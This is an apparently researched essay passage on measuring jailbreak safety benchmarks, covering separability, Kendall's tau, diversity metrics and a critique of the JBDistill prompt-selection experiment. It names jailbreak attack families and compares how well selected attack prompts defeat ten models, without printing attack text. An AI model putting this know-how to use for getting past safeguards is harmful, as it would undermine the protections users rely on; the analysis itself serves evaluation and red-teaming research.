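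The strictness of non-overlap does reduce false positives. If two models are equally safe, the direct test wrongly distinguishes them 5% of the time, while non-overlap does so only about 0.6% of the time. Among 45 pairs of equally safe models, the direct test would produce about two false differences on average, and non-overlap would usually produce none.

Both conditions also ignore the fact that all models answer the same prompts. Some prompts get past most models and others get past very few, so the scores of two models tend to go up and down together when the prompts change. A paired test uses this. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the first model fails, and $c$ the number on which only the second fails. The difference in ASR is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

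$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Model A fails 70 of Y's prompts and B fails 80. If the scores are treated as independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 6.1 points, which is too large to distinguish the models. But if B fails every prompt that A fails, plus ten more, then $b=0$ and $c=10$, the standard error falls to 3.0 points, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. At the other extreme, if A and B share only 50 failures, then $b=20$ and $c=30$, the standard error rises to 7.0 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

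Nobody can tell from the two ASRs which of these is true, so a benchmark builder should publish the verdict on every prompt. Pairing the bootstrap is also simple, since it only means scoring both models on the same resampled prompts and recording the difference each time.

### Several prompts for one goal

Y's 100 prompts cover only 20 goals, with five wordings of each. A model that helps with one wording of a request is probably more likely to help with another, so the five results for a goal partly repeat one another. The calculations so far have treated the prompts as independent, which makes the ordinary interval too narrow.

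If there are $m$ prompts for each goal, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts with the same goal, the interval should be wider by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a model either fails all five prompts for a goal or passes all five, $\rho$ is 1 and Y provides only as much evidence as 20 independent prompts. The interval for A then widens from ±9 points to ±20. Even a weak correlation can reduce Y's separability to zero, because its only separated pair, A and D, stops being separated once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.2. X doesn't have this problem because it has one prompt for each goal.

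The solution is to draw goals instead of prompts in the bootstrap and include all the prompts for each goal drawn. Zhang and colleagues made benchmarks of 500 prompts from 200 goals, an average of at least 2.5 prompts for each goal used, but they don't say whether they redrew goals or prompts. If they redrew prompts and $\rho$ is 0.3, for example, their intervals should be about 20% wider, and some of the separated pairs might then overlap. Redrawing prompts would also affect comparisons with benchmarks that have one prompt per goal, because only the intervals for the benchmarks with several prompts per goal would be too narrow.

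### Why a very high average ASR brings scores together

An ASR can't exceed 100%, so a high average leaves little room for differences between models. If ten models have an average ASR of 95%, their shortfalls from 100% total 50 points, so at most five models can be at 90% or lower.

The intervals also get narrower near 100%, but this only partly makes up for the smaller gaps. Suppose one model's odds of failing are always twice another's, however effective the prompts are. (The odds are ASR / (1 − ASR), so an ASR of 90% means odds of 9 to 1.) The table shows what happens on a benchmark of 500 prompts as the prompts become more effective.

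| ASR of the safer model | ASR of the less safe model | Gap (points) | Gap needed for non-overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The two models are equally different in every row, but their intervals are well apart in the first, barely apart in the second and overlapping in the third. The gap between the models' scores shrinks roughly in proportion to $a(1-a)$, while the width of the intervals shrinks only in proportion to its square root, so the gap shrinks faster.

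Zhang and colleagues noticed this tension in their own results. When most prompts work against most models, the differences between models shrink. Differences also shrink near 0%, where a saturated benchmark's scores lie, but there more effective prompts raise the average ASR and can raise separability too. If every model's odds of failing X became nine times as high, the ASRs would be about 32%, 50%, 61% and 90%. The average would rise from 20% to 58%, and four of the six pairs would be separated instead of three. Raising the average conflicts with raising separability mainly when the average is already well above 50%.

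This is only a tendency. A benchmark on which every model has an ASR of exactly 50% has no spread, even though an average ASR of 50% leaves the most room for models to differ.

### Checking that a ranking repeats

One can also build the benchmark again, or split it in half, and check whether the models come out in the same order. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation. If $C$ pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties,

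$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\binom{k}{2}}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(\tau+1)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one of their benchmarks without using any of its original prompts. The two versions' rankings of ten models had a $\tau$ of 0.82, meaning that 41 of the 45 pairs of models kept their order. The model with circuit breakers probably came first in both rankings, which would account for nine of those 41 pairs. For the other nine models, $\tau$ would then be 0.78.

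A benchmark can rank models in nearly the same order on new prompts even if its separability is low. Suppose the ASRs on X and Y are the models' true rates, and someone draws 100 new prompts of the same kind for each benchmark. If the prompts are independent, the expected $\tau$ between the old and new rankings is about 0.92 for X and 0.87 for Y, although X's separability is three times Y's. Most pairs of models on Y are likely to keep their order even though their ASRs are too close to count as separated.

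But $\tau$ counts a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a swap between the safest and the least safe. It also can't distinguish a correct ranking from a wrong one that repeats. If the judge is too harsh on one model's style of answer, it will probably be too harsh on that style in the next set of prompts as well.

### Signal and noise

Bootstrap intervals cover only one source of chance, the selection of prompts. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied another one. A language model changes throughout its training, and its score on a benchmark can go up or down between two saved versions, called checkpoints, for no important reason. They define a benchmark's signal as the range of the models' scores divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average:

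$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|\,/\,\bar m}{\mathrm{SD}(\text{last checkpoints})\,/\,\bar m_{\text{checkpoints}}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the final score of model $j$. To test whether this ratio is useful, for each benchmark they ranked small models trained on 25 different collections of text, then checked how many pairs kept the same order when larger models were trained on the same collections. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in this agreement across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

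They also tried more than 20 formulas for the signal. When divided by the average, the range and the SD each explained about 57% of the variation in that analysis. Without the division, the range and the MAD explained about 46% and 45%. Which common measure of spread one uses therefore seems to matter less than whether one compares the spread with the noise.

However, dividing spread by the average is risky with safety scores, because which benchmark has more signal can depend on whether one counts failures or successes. X's range is 2.25 times its average ASR, and Y's is 0.25 times. If the builder reports harmless response rates instead, the ranges stay the same, but the averages become 80% for X and 18.75% for Y. The relative range is then 0.56 for X and 1.07 for Y, so Y now has more signal. The full ratio is less vulnerable to this because it also divides the noise by an average.

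The paper covers knowledge, mathematics and coding benchmarks but no safety benchmarks, so its numbers may not apply to them. Its results still show a weakness in separability, because some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, have little uncertainty from the selection of questions but a lot of noise between checkpoints. Adding questions doesn't necessarily reduce this noise. A set of over 30,000 machine-written questions made with AutoBencher had more of it than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test.

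Adding prompts can push separability close to 100% because it narrows every interval. With 50,000 independent prompts, the interval at an ASR of 50% is only ±0.4 points, so many of the "separated" pairs might be no further apart than two checkpoints of the same model. A company can check this with its own checkpoints. Outside testers usually can't, but they can at least run the whole test several times with random word choice and see how much each ASR changes.

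The ratio also depends on which models are tested. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, it fell from 8.7 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 for models with about 32 billion. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 for models with 7 billion, because the smallest models could solve very few of the problems. A published separability figure may likewise not hold for newer models.

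### What separates the models

A benchmark with higher separability can agree less with human judgments. Li, Chiang and colleagues measured separability and also compared each benchmark's ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of the pairs, but its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one (on a scale from −1 to 1). In another experiment, 250 random prompts from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT separated 75.6% of the pairs, but the correlation with the human ranking was only 0.46.

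The choice of judge can also leave a benchmark with high separability but weaker agreement with human votes. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs and had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human votes. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, it still separated 81.6%, but the correlation fell to 0.71. Judges may also reward style. When Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. The advantage disappeared when they corrected for length and formatting.

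Zhang and colleagues adopted separability for safety but not the comparison with human rankings, probably because no similar public ranking of models by safety exists. Without one, differences created by errors can be mistaken for discrimination. With 500 prompts, the two equally unsafe models that a faulty judge scored at 46% and 60% would count as a separated pair.

Even with a perfect judge, the models may differ in something other than safety. A benchmark consisting only of requests for song lyrics could have a wide range, high separability, a perfectly repeatable ranking and little noise, but it would rank the models that don't know the lyrics as the safest.

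## Diversity and coverage: what they measure and how they mislead

A benchmark made up only of requests for song lyrics tests a single kind of harm, and neither average ASR nor separability would reveal this. Builders therefore often report a figure for diversity or coverage too. "Diversity" can mean varied wording, varied meaning or breadth over a list of harms. Consider these three prompts:

- how do I forge a passport
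- how do I forge a cheque
- ways to make fake travel papers

The passport and cheque prompts share five of their six words but concern different documents. The passport and travel-papers prompts have no words in common but ask for almost the same thing. If the builder's list of harms has a single entry for forgery, all three prompts fall under it and cover one harm.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) call varied wording "form" diversity and varied meaning "content" diversity. They observe that it is fairly easy to vary the form without changing the content, but almost impossible to do the reverse.

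### Varied wording: Self-BLEU

Some text generators collapse into producing nearly the same sentence again and again. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed Self-BLEU to detect this. It reuses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. For a set $P$ of prompts, one computes the BLEU score of each prompt with all the others as references, and takes the mean:

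$$\text{Self-BLEU}(P)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\mathrm{BLEU}\big(p,\,P\setminus\{p\}\big)$$

A higher Self-BLEU means less varied wording. If BLEU counts only single words, the passport and cheque prompts each score 5/6 and the travel-papers prompt scores 0, so Self-BLEU, the average of the three, is 0.56.

Papers use the name Self-BLEU for different calculations. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which generates attack prompts, compares prompts in pairs on single words and reports one minus the result as its diversity score. The three pairs here have overlaps of 5/6, 0 and 0, so Self-BLEU falls to 0.28 and the diversity score is 0.72. With Zhu and colleagues' definition, the diversity score would be 0.44. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, average Self-BLEU over sequences of one to five words. Changing the sequence length can reverse a comparison.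 Among the generators that Zhu and colleagues tested, LeakGAN had a higher Self-BLEU than TextGAN for two-word sequences (0.97 against 0.94) but a lower one for three-word sequences (0.91 against 0.93).

Self-BLEU also rises with the number of prompts, because a larger set gives each word more chances of a match. *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (2020) derives this for a simplified case, in which a word with probability $q$ has a match among $r$ references with probability $1-(1-q)^r$. If $q$ is 1%, the probability of a match is 63% with 99 references and 99% with 499. A benchmark of 500 prompts will therefore look more repetitive than a random 100 of its own prompts. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares texts by models with texts by people. It avoids the problem by drawing 20 random samples of the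 models' texts, each the same size as the human set, and averaging the results. It also averages over pairs, which by itself removes most of the dependence on size.

Self-BLEU can also understate the diversity of attack-derived benchmarks. If a builder puts the same 300-word jailbreak text in front of 100 different ten-word goals, at least 300 of the 310 words in every prompt occur in the others. Self-BLEU on single words is then at least about 0.97, although the benchmark covers 100 goals. Self-BLEU is most useful for finding near-copies and fixed templates. It needs no other model, and anyone can trace a high value to the repeated words and decide whether the repetition matters.

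### Varied meaning: embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text $p$ into a vector $\phi(p)$, and texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean pairwise embedding distance of $n$ prompts is

$$D=1-\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\phi(p_i),\phi(p_j)\big)$$

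Suppose an ideal embedding model gives the passport and travel-papers prompts the same vector and puts the cheque prompt at right angles to it. The cosines are 1, 0 and 0, and $D$ is 0.67. The travel-papers prompt, which added the most to the variety of wording, adds no new meaning.

Averaging over pairs works badly on large sets. In the invented example, benchmark X has one prompt for each of 100 goals, and Y has five wordings of each of 20 goals. If the vectors for different goals are at right angles and all wordings of a goal have the same vector, $D$ is 1 for X. Only 200 of Y's 4,950 pairs share a goal, so its $D$ is 0.96. Y has a fifth as many goals as X, but the two values of $D$ are almost equal.

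### Counting distinct prompts: the Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, criticise average dissimilarity for exactly this reason: it becomes less sensitive as the number of distinct kinds of item grows. Their alternative comes from ecology. Ecologists describe the diversity of a population by the exponential of its entropy, which equals $n$ if the population is divided evenly among $n$ species, and less if some species are more common than others. To apply this without having species, Friedman and Dieng start from a matrix $K$ that contains the similarity of every pair of items, with 1 for an item's similarity to itself. They divide $K$ by $n$ and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The Vendi score is

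$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all the items are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. If a set consists of groups of identical items, and the groups have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. For the three forgery prompts, with the ideal embedding model, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89, slightly below the 2 that two distinct requests would get. Under the same assumptions, the score is 100 for X and 20 for Y.

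Real embeddings don't give such clean counts. All the prompts in a safety benchmark are harmful requests, often in the same language and format, so even unrelated ones may have fairly high similarity. If the similarity were 0.5 for every pair of different goals, the Vendi score would be about 19 for X and 8 for Y. X would still score higher, but 19 would not be the number of harms it tests. Scores also depend on the embedding model, and a set of $n$ prompts can't score above $n$, so comparisons need the same model and the same number of prompts.

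The user chooses the similarity function, which need not use embeddings. It could measure shared words. It could also be 1 for two prompts in the same harm category and 0 otherwise, which makes the score an effective number of categories. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, called the order, that controls how much weight rare items get. For the forgery prompts, the score is 1.94 at order 0.5 and 1.5 at infinite order, where it depends only on the largest eigenvalue. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

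### Do these measures agree with human judgement?

Tevet and Berant tested several diversity measures on sets of responses whose diversity they controlled. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, such as the opening of a story, with content as different as possible. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the original sets higher than the rephrased ones.

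The share of distinct word sequences, a measure of wording, had rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.57 with the true labels across three tasks. Cosine similarity between Sentence-BERT embeddings did better, at 0.59 to 0.77, and human ratings of the sets did best, at 0.63 to 0.85. All the automatic measures of meaning did substantially worse on a harder collection, which Tevet and Berant chose so that wording did not predict the labels.

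*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 diversity measures on sets of four everyday sentences, counting how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o's ratings about which of two sets was more diverse. Self-BLEU agreed 48% to 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Measures based on embeddings, including the Vendi score, agreed 72% to 81% of the time.

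These totals make Self-BLEU look worse than it probably is. Some of the sets contained deliberate nonsense or sentences with shuffled words, and GPT-4o had instructions not to count nonsense as diversity. On those sets, Self-BLEU with three-word sequences agreed with GPT-4o only 28% to 40% of the time. On sensible sentences it agreed 67% to 74% of the time, which is 4 to 10 points below the Vendi score with embeddings at order 0.5. On another dataset, of explanations for why a statement makes no sense, both metrics agreed with GPT-4o about 77% of the time. Five trained people checked GPT-4o's choices on 70 pairs, all of them sensible sentences, and matched those choices 80.6% of the time on average. They agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

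On the low-quality sets, the embedding measures agreed almost perfectly with one another but much less with measures of wording. For small sets, whether a metric measures wording or meaning seems to matter more than whether it uses mean distance or the Vendi score. This may not hold for a benchmark of 500 prompts, because the flattening that separates mean distance from the Vendi score barely appears with four sentences.

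Neither study used safety prompts, and it would be difficult for people to judge the diversity of a whole benchmark directly. In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, people struggled to judge sets of more than ten items and gave low diversity ratings to badly written sets. A benchmark builder could still collect human judgements on small samples. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) has people decide which of two sets of images is more diverse, then compares their choices with Vendi scores computed using several embedding models. The same design would work with sets of five harmful requests, and could show which embedding model best tracks differences in harm.

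### Style, nonsense and harmless prompts

An embedding represents the whole text, including its style and length. If an attack algorithm hides a ten-word request in a 300-word story, the story may affect the embedding more than the request does. Different stories around the same request could therefore lie far apart, and stories in the same style around different requests could lie close together. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that prompts with varied embeddings don't necessarily have varied attack styles or categories of risk. A builder can reduce this problem by embedding the seed goals instead of the finished prompts.

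*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes 300 harmless prompts that human experts wrote in the aggressive style of attack prompts, to test whether safety training had taught a model to react to style instead of meaning. The same prompts can also test an embedding model. If it places them nearer to the attacks they imitate than to ordinary harmless requests, its distances partly measure style.

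Prompts that don't belong in a safety benchmark can raise its diversity too. Adding "how do I bake bread" to the three forgery prompts, with an embedding at right angles to theirs, raises the mean distance from 0.67 to 0.83 and the Vendi score from 1.89 to 2.83. Nonsense has a similar effect. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala shuffled the words in GPT-4 Turbo's sentences, the diversity score based on Self-BLEU rose from 80 to 97 out of 100. Mean embedding distance hardly changed (from 26.8 to 27.6), but it rose to 42.0 for sentences that the model had written to be nonsensical. This matters for safety benchmarks because some attacks, such as GCG, add strings of characters that mean nothing to a reader. Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the Vendi score with a separate measure of quality, which for a safety benchmark would include a check that each prompt asks for something harmful.

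With those checks in place, embedding measures are reasonable for comparing two sets of similar style and length, or for finding clusters of near-identical requests that Self-BLEU would miss, but they can't show which harms are absent.

### Coverage

To find absent harms, one needs a list. Zhang and colleagues start from a fixed list $G$ of seed goals and define coverage as the share of goals for which the benchmark $B$ has at least one prompt:

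$$\mathrm{Cov}(B)=\frac{\big|\{g\in G:\ (g,p)\in B\text{ for some }p\}\big|}{|G|}$$

X covers all 100 goals and Y covers 20, so their coverage is 100% and 20%. Measuring coverage requires no model or judge, and anyone with the list can check it. Coverage is also easy to raise, since a prompt counts even if every model refuses it.

The figure depends entirely on the list. Zhang and colleagues use 200 of HarmBench's goals, which fall into seven categories. A benchmark with one prompt from each category would cover 100% of the categories but only 3.5% of the goals. They prefer to count goals because the measure is finer, but even full coverage of the goals proves nothing about harms that HarmBench's list omits. (Some builders measure coverage by closeness to the prompts in other datasets, which then serve as the list.)

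A benchmark can also cover every risk category and every attack style while missing most combinations of the two. SEAS has five risk categories and nine attack styles. Nine prompts could include all of them but would cover at most nine of the 45 possible combinations. A model might resist role-play attacks in general but fail on role-play about one subject, and those nine prompts would probably miss that weakness.

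### Versatility

Zhang and colleagues use versatility to measure how many goals the benchmark actually succeeds on. For each model, they take the share of all the goals on the list for which at least one prompt succeeds, and then average over the $k$ models:

$$\mathrm{Ver}(B)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\big|\{g\in G:\ J(g,M_j(p))=1\text{ for some }(g,p)\in B\}\big|}{|G|}$$

Versatility can never exceed coverage, because only goals that have a prompt in the benchmark can have a success. If the benchmark has exactly one prompt for every goal on the list, versatility equals average ASR, because the number of goals with a success equals the number of successful prompts. HarmBench, for example, scores 18.4% on both in Zhang and colleagues' measurements. In such a case, versatility adds no evidence of diversity.

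X's versatility is therefore 20%. Y's is between 16.25% and 20%. It can't be higher because Y covers only 20 of the 100 goals, and it can't be lower because A's 70 failures must involve at least 14 goals, B's 80 at least 16, C's 85 at least 17 and D's 90 at least 18. The table includes the embedding measures under the idealised assumptions used earlier.

| Statistic | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 20% | 81.25% |
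| Mean embedding distance (idealised) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Vendi score (idealised) | 100 | 20 |
| Coverage | 100% | 20% |
| Versatility | 20% | 16.25–20% |

Models fail Y's prompts about four times as often as X's, but on average Y finds failures on no more goals than X does. This is only because of D, for which X finds failures on 50 goals and Y on 18 to 20. For A, B and C, Y finds failures on more goals than X. The counts for A are 14 to 20 with Y and 5 with X, so someone testing a model as safe as A would learn about more kinds of failure from Y, despite its low coverage.

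More prompts per goal also raise versatility, just as they raise an ASR counted by goal, even if the prompts are no better. The judge's false positives accumulate too. If they are independent and occur at a rate of 12%, a model that never produced anything harmful would contribute a versatility of 47% with five prompts per goal. A fair comparison therefore uses the same list, panel, judge and number of prompts per goal. Versatility is then a good guide to how many different goals a developer will find failures on, provided the goals differ from one another.

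### Equal counts and unequal harms

Benchmark builders often include the same number of prompts for each category so that no category dominates. This maximises the effective number of categories, but harms are not equally common in real use or equally serious. A benchmark with two unrelated categories has an effective number of 2.0 if it divides its prompts evenly and 1.38 if it divides them 90 to 10. If 90% of real harmful requests belonged to the larger category, the 90-to-10 benchmark would match real use but score lower on diversity.

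Severity can matter even more. Suppose a benchmark has ten prompts in each of ten categories. One model fails only the ten prompts about insults, and another fails only the ten about biological weapons. Both have an ASR of 10% and contribute the same versatility. A builder could give each category $c$ a weight $w_c$, with the weights adding up to 1, and report $\sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{ASR}_c$. But weighting by frequency requires data on real use, and weighting by severity requires judging how many insults are as bad as one usable set of instructions for a weapon. Publishing the ASR for each category lets readers apply their own weights.

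## Hand-written, attack-generated and selected prompts compared: the JBDistill experiment

X and Y are invented, but Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with 16 real benchmarks. They were testing JBDistill, their method of building a pool of attack prompts and selecting from it. They scored each benchmark on average ASR, separability, versatility and coverage. Some benchmarks consist of plain requests that people wrote, some of the unselected output of one attack algorithm, and some of prompts selected from the pool.

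Most of the benchmarks start from the same 200 seed goals, which HarmBench calls its standard behaviours. The four development models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. The main results come from ten other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, larger or newer relatives of the development models, and the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. The newest of the ten date from early 2025, so the ASRs may be quite different for current models.

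The target size for each benchmark was 500 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues drew 500 at random from any that had more. Llama 3.3 70B judged every single-turn response, using instructions from earlier work. A difference between two of these benchmarks therefore can't come from a weaker panel or different judging instructions.

### Four ways to choose 500 prompts

Zhang and colleagues count how many of the four development models each prompt in the pool succeeds against, then compare four selection rules.

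- Random selection ignores the counts and draws 500 prompts from the pool.
- Most-successful selection takes the 500 prompts with the highest counts and breaks ties at random. It may take many prompts for one goal and none for another.
- Best-per-goal selection goes through the list of goals again and again, taking one prompt for each goal. It picks the prompt that succeeds against the most development models, but counts only models that no earlier pick for that goal has beaten.
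- Combined selection takes the single most successful prompt for each goal, then fills the remaining 300 places with the most successful prompts left in the pool, whatever their goals.

A small invented pool shows how the rules differ. Goal P has four prompts, which succeed against 4, 4, 3 and 3 of the development models. Goal Q has three prompts. Two succeed only against models 1 and 2, and the third succeeds only against model 3. The benchmark has room for four prompts.

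Most-successful selection takes all four prompts for P. They succeed in 14 of 16 trials on the development models, but none covers Q. Combined selection takes three prompts for P and one of the better ones for Q, for 13 successes. Best-per-goal selection takes two for P and two for Q. Its second prompt for Q is the one that succeeds on model 3, because models 1 and 2 have already failed on Q. Best-per-goal selection gets only 10 or 11 successes, but it finds a failure on Q for three of the four models, while combined selection finds one for two of them.

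In best-per-goal selection, if the first prompt chosen for an easy goal succeeds against all four models, every later prompt for that goal has a count of zero, and the published procedure has no rule for choosing among them. Filling 500 places from 200 goals takes two or three prompts per goal, so many of the later picks may be arbitrary.

### The results

The table lists the single-turn benchmarks, in which each prompt is one message. The number in brackets is how many of the 45 model pairs the benchmark separated.

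| Benchmark | Average ASR | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% (34) | 18.4% | 100% |
| DAN prompts | 27.4% | 75.6% (34) | 42.1% | 97.5% |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 86.7% (39) | 63.2% | 100% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 51.3% | 86.7% (39) | 64.2% | 94% |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 48.6% | 88.9% (40) | 63.2% | 98% |
| TAP | 52.4% | 86.7% (39) | 66.1% | 98.5% |
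| PAP | 69.9% | 77.8% (35) | 76.2% | 98.5% |
| JBDistill, random | 53.1% | 86.7% (39) | 66.7% | 95% |
| JBDistill, most successful | 81.8% | 71.1% (32) | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| JBDistill, best per goal | 73.3% | 84.4% (38) | 85.4% | 100% |
| JBDistill, combined | 80.3% | 75.6% (34) | 81.0% | 100% |

HarmBench is the only row of plain, hand-written requests. The DAN prompts add jailbreak texts collected from the internet before HarmBench's goals, and WildJailbreaks combines its own harmful requests with tactics devised by people. Each of the next four rows contains the prompts that one attack algorithm produced when run on the development models. The same four algorithms produced the pool from which the prompts in the last four rows were selected.

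Zhang and colleagues conclude that JBDistill far outperforms the other benchmarks in average ASR and versatility while maintaining separability. The claim about average ASR holds for all three of their selection rules, but the claims about versatility and separability depend on the selection rule and the benchmark being compared.

The table appears to compare prompt sets with different numbers of prompts per goal. The paper doesn't say how many prompts HarmBench supplied, but HarmBench's versatility equals its average ASR, which suggests one prompt per goal, or 200 prompts rather than 500. Best-per-goal selection had two or three prompts per goal, so the difference in versatility between 18.4% and 85.4% partly reflects the extra attempts.

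WildJailbreaks also has equal values for average ASR and versatility, so it too seems to have one prompt per goal, though the goals are its own and not HarmBench's. If its 500 prompts make 500 different requests, a versatility of 63.2% means that the average model failed on 316 of them, which is more than the total number of goals in the JBDistill benchmarks. Some of those requests may be near-copies. Either way, the table can't show that best-per-goal selection finds more kinds of failure than WildJailbreaks does.

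### What the attacks add and what selection adds

Average ASR rises from 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests to 53.1% for a random draw from the pool, and to 81.8% for the most successful prompts. About 35 points of the increase therefore come from rewording the requests with attack algorithms, and another 29 from selection.

Some of those 29 points may come from easier goals rather than better wording, because most-successful selection leaves out 45 of the 200 goals. Best-per-goal selection helps check this because it gives every goal two or three prompts. Its average ASR is still 73.3%, about 20 points above random selection. Random selection covers 95% of the goals, so its mix of goals was probably fairly even too. Better wording therefore seems to account for at least 20 of the 29 points, provided the judge is equally reliable on both sets.

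A developer reading the failures would probably care more about how many different goals they involve. This table converts the percentages into counts for the average model.

| Selection rule | Successful prompts (of 500) | Goals with a success (of 200) | Goals with any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 266 | 133 | 190 |
| Most successful | 409 | 134 | 155 |
| Best per goal | 367 | 171 | 200 |
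| Combined | 402 | 162 | 200 |

Most-successful selection produces 143 more harmful responses per model than random selection, but these cover hardly any additional goals. The model with circuit breakers failed on only 35 of the 500 selected prompts, so it failed on at most 35 goals. For the average across all ten models to reach 134, the other nine must have failed on an average of at least about 145 of the 155 goals included. More prompts for those goals could therefore add very little, and the selection has no prompts for the other 45 goals.

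Unselected PAP prompts also have a higher versatility (76.2%) than those chosen by most-successful selection. The three other attack algorithms score about the same as random selection.

A breakdown by category would not reveal the missing goals. Of the 500 most successful prompts, 28% concern misinformation, 23% cybercrime, 21% other illegal activities, 13% general harm, 10% chemical and biological harm, and 5% harassment. The effective number of categories is 5.3 out of a possible 6, so the prompts are spread fairly evenly. (The paper mentions seven categories, but its chart has six, which add up to 100%. The seventh is presumably copyright, so models that don't know the lyrics shouldn't be a problem here.) Zhang and colleagues describe the benchmark as diverse based on this breakdown, but they don't say which 45 goals it lacks. These may well be the goals that models are best protected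 against, in which case the benchmark would fail to detect a model that is poorly protected against them.

Combined selection is probably a better choice than most-successful selection for anyone who wants a high average ASR. Its average ASR is 1.5 points lower, but it finds failures on 28 more goals.

### Random selection separates the most pairs

The most successful prompts have the lowest separability in the table. They separate 32 pairs of models and HarmBench separates 34, a difference that could easily be chance. But HarmBench probably used only 200 prompts, and 200 prompts give confidence intervals about 58% wider than 500 of the same kind would. Per prompt, the plain requests seem to separate these ten models better than the most successful attacks do.

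This may be because six of the ten models have ASRs between 90% and 100% on the most successful prompts. The safest of these six is Gemma 2 27B, with an ASR of 90.2%, followed by Llama 3.1 70B with 93.8%. With 500 prompts, the intervals of these two models overlap.

Best-per-goal selection, one of three single-turn rules that Zhang and colleagues propose, separates 38 pairs. Random selection, which they treat as a baseline, separates 39, and the output of the Adversarial Reasoning attack separates 40. Their statement that best-per-goal selection "achieves the best separability" is therefore true only among their own three single-turn rules.

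However, a difference of one or two pairs does not show that one benchmark separates models better than another, because the paper gives one result for each benchmark and no error margin for separability. The 45 pairs are also not independent, since a shift in one model's ASR can change several pairs at once. Even the seven-pair gap between random and most-successful selection might involve only a few models. That gap is more believable than the smaller ones because there is a clear reason for it, and because the unselected prompts from the four attacks also separated more pairs (35 to 40) than the most successful prompts did.

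The evidence for best-per-goal selection is fairly favourable. Compared with random selection, it adds about 20 points of average ASR and 19 points of versatility, and any loss of separability is too small to measure here. Separability may hold up because the method has to include prompts for difficult goals, which some models still refuse.

### Conversations instead of single messages

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment using four other attack algorithms and multi-turn prompts, each of which is a conversation. The judge scored only the model's final answer.

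| Selection rule | Average ASR | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.0% | 68.9% (31) | 59.5% | 90.5% |
| Most successful | 77.5% | 71.1% (32) | 76.1% | 89.5% |
| Best per goal | 64.0% | 62.2% (28) | 85.5% | 100% |
| Combined | 78.1% | 80.0% (36) | 83.0% | 100% |

Average ASR and separability no longer conflict here, because combined selection has the highest value for both. Best-per-goal selection was the best of the three proposed rules at separating models in the single-turn experiment, but it is now the worst. A builder who had looked only at the single-turn results would have chosen the wrong rule for separating models with multi-turn conversations.

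Versatility is more consistent. Best-per-goal selection comes first in both experiments, with almost the same score, and combined selection comes second.

On the ten other models, combined selection also has a higher average ASR than most-successful selection, by 0.6 points. This can't happen on the development models, because most-successful selection takes the prompts with the most successes there. The number of development models a prompt succeeds against is therefore only a rough guide to its success on other models, and small differences in that number may not matter.

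### Do the prompts favour or penalise certain model families?

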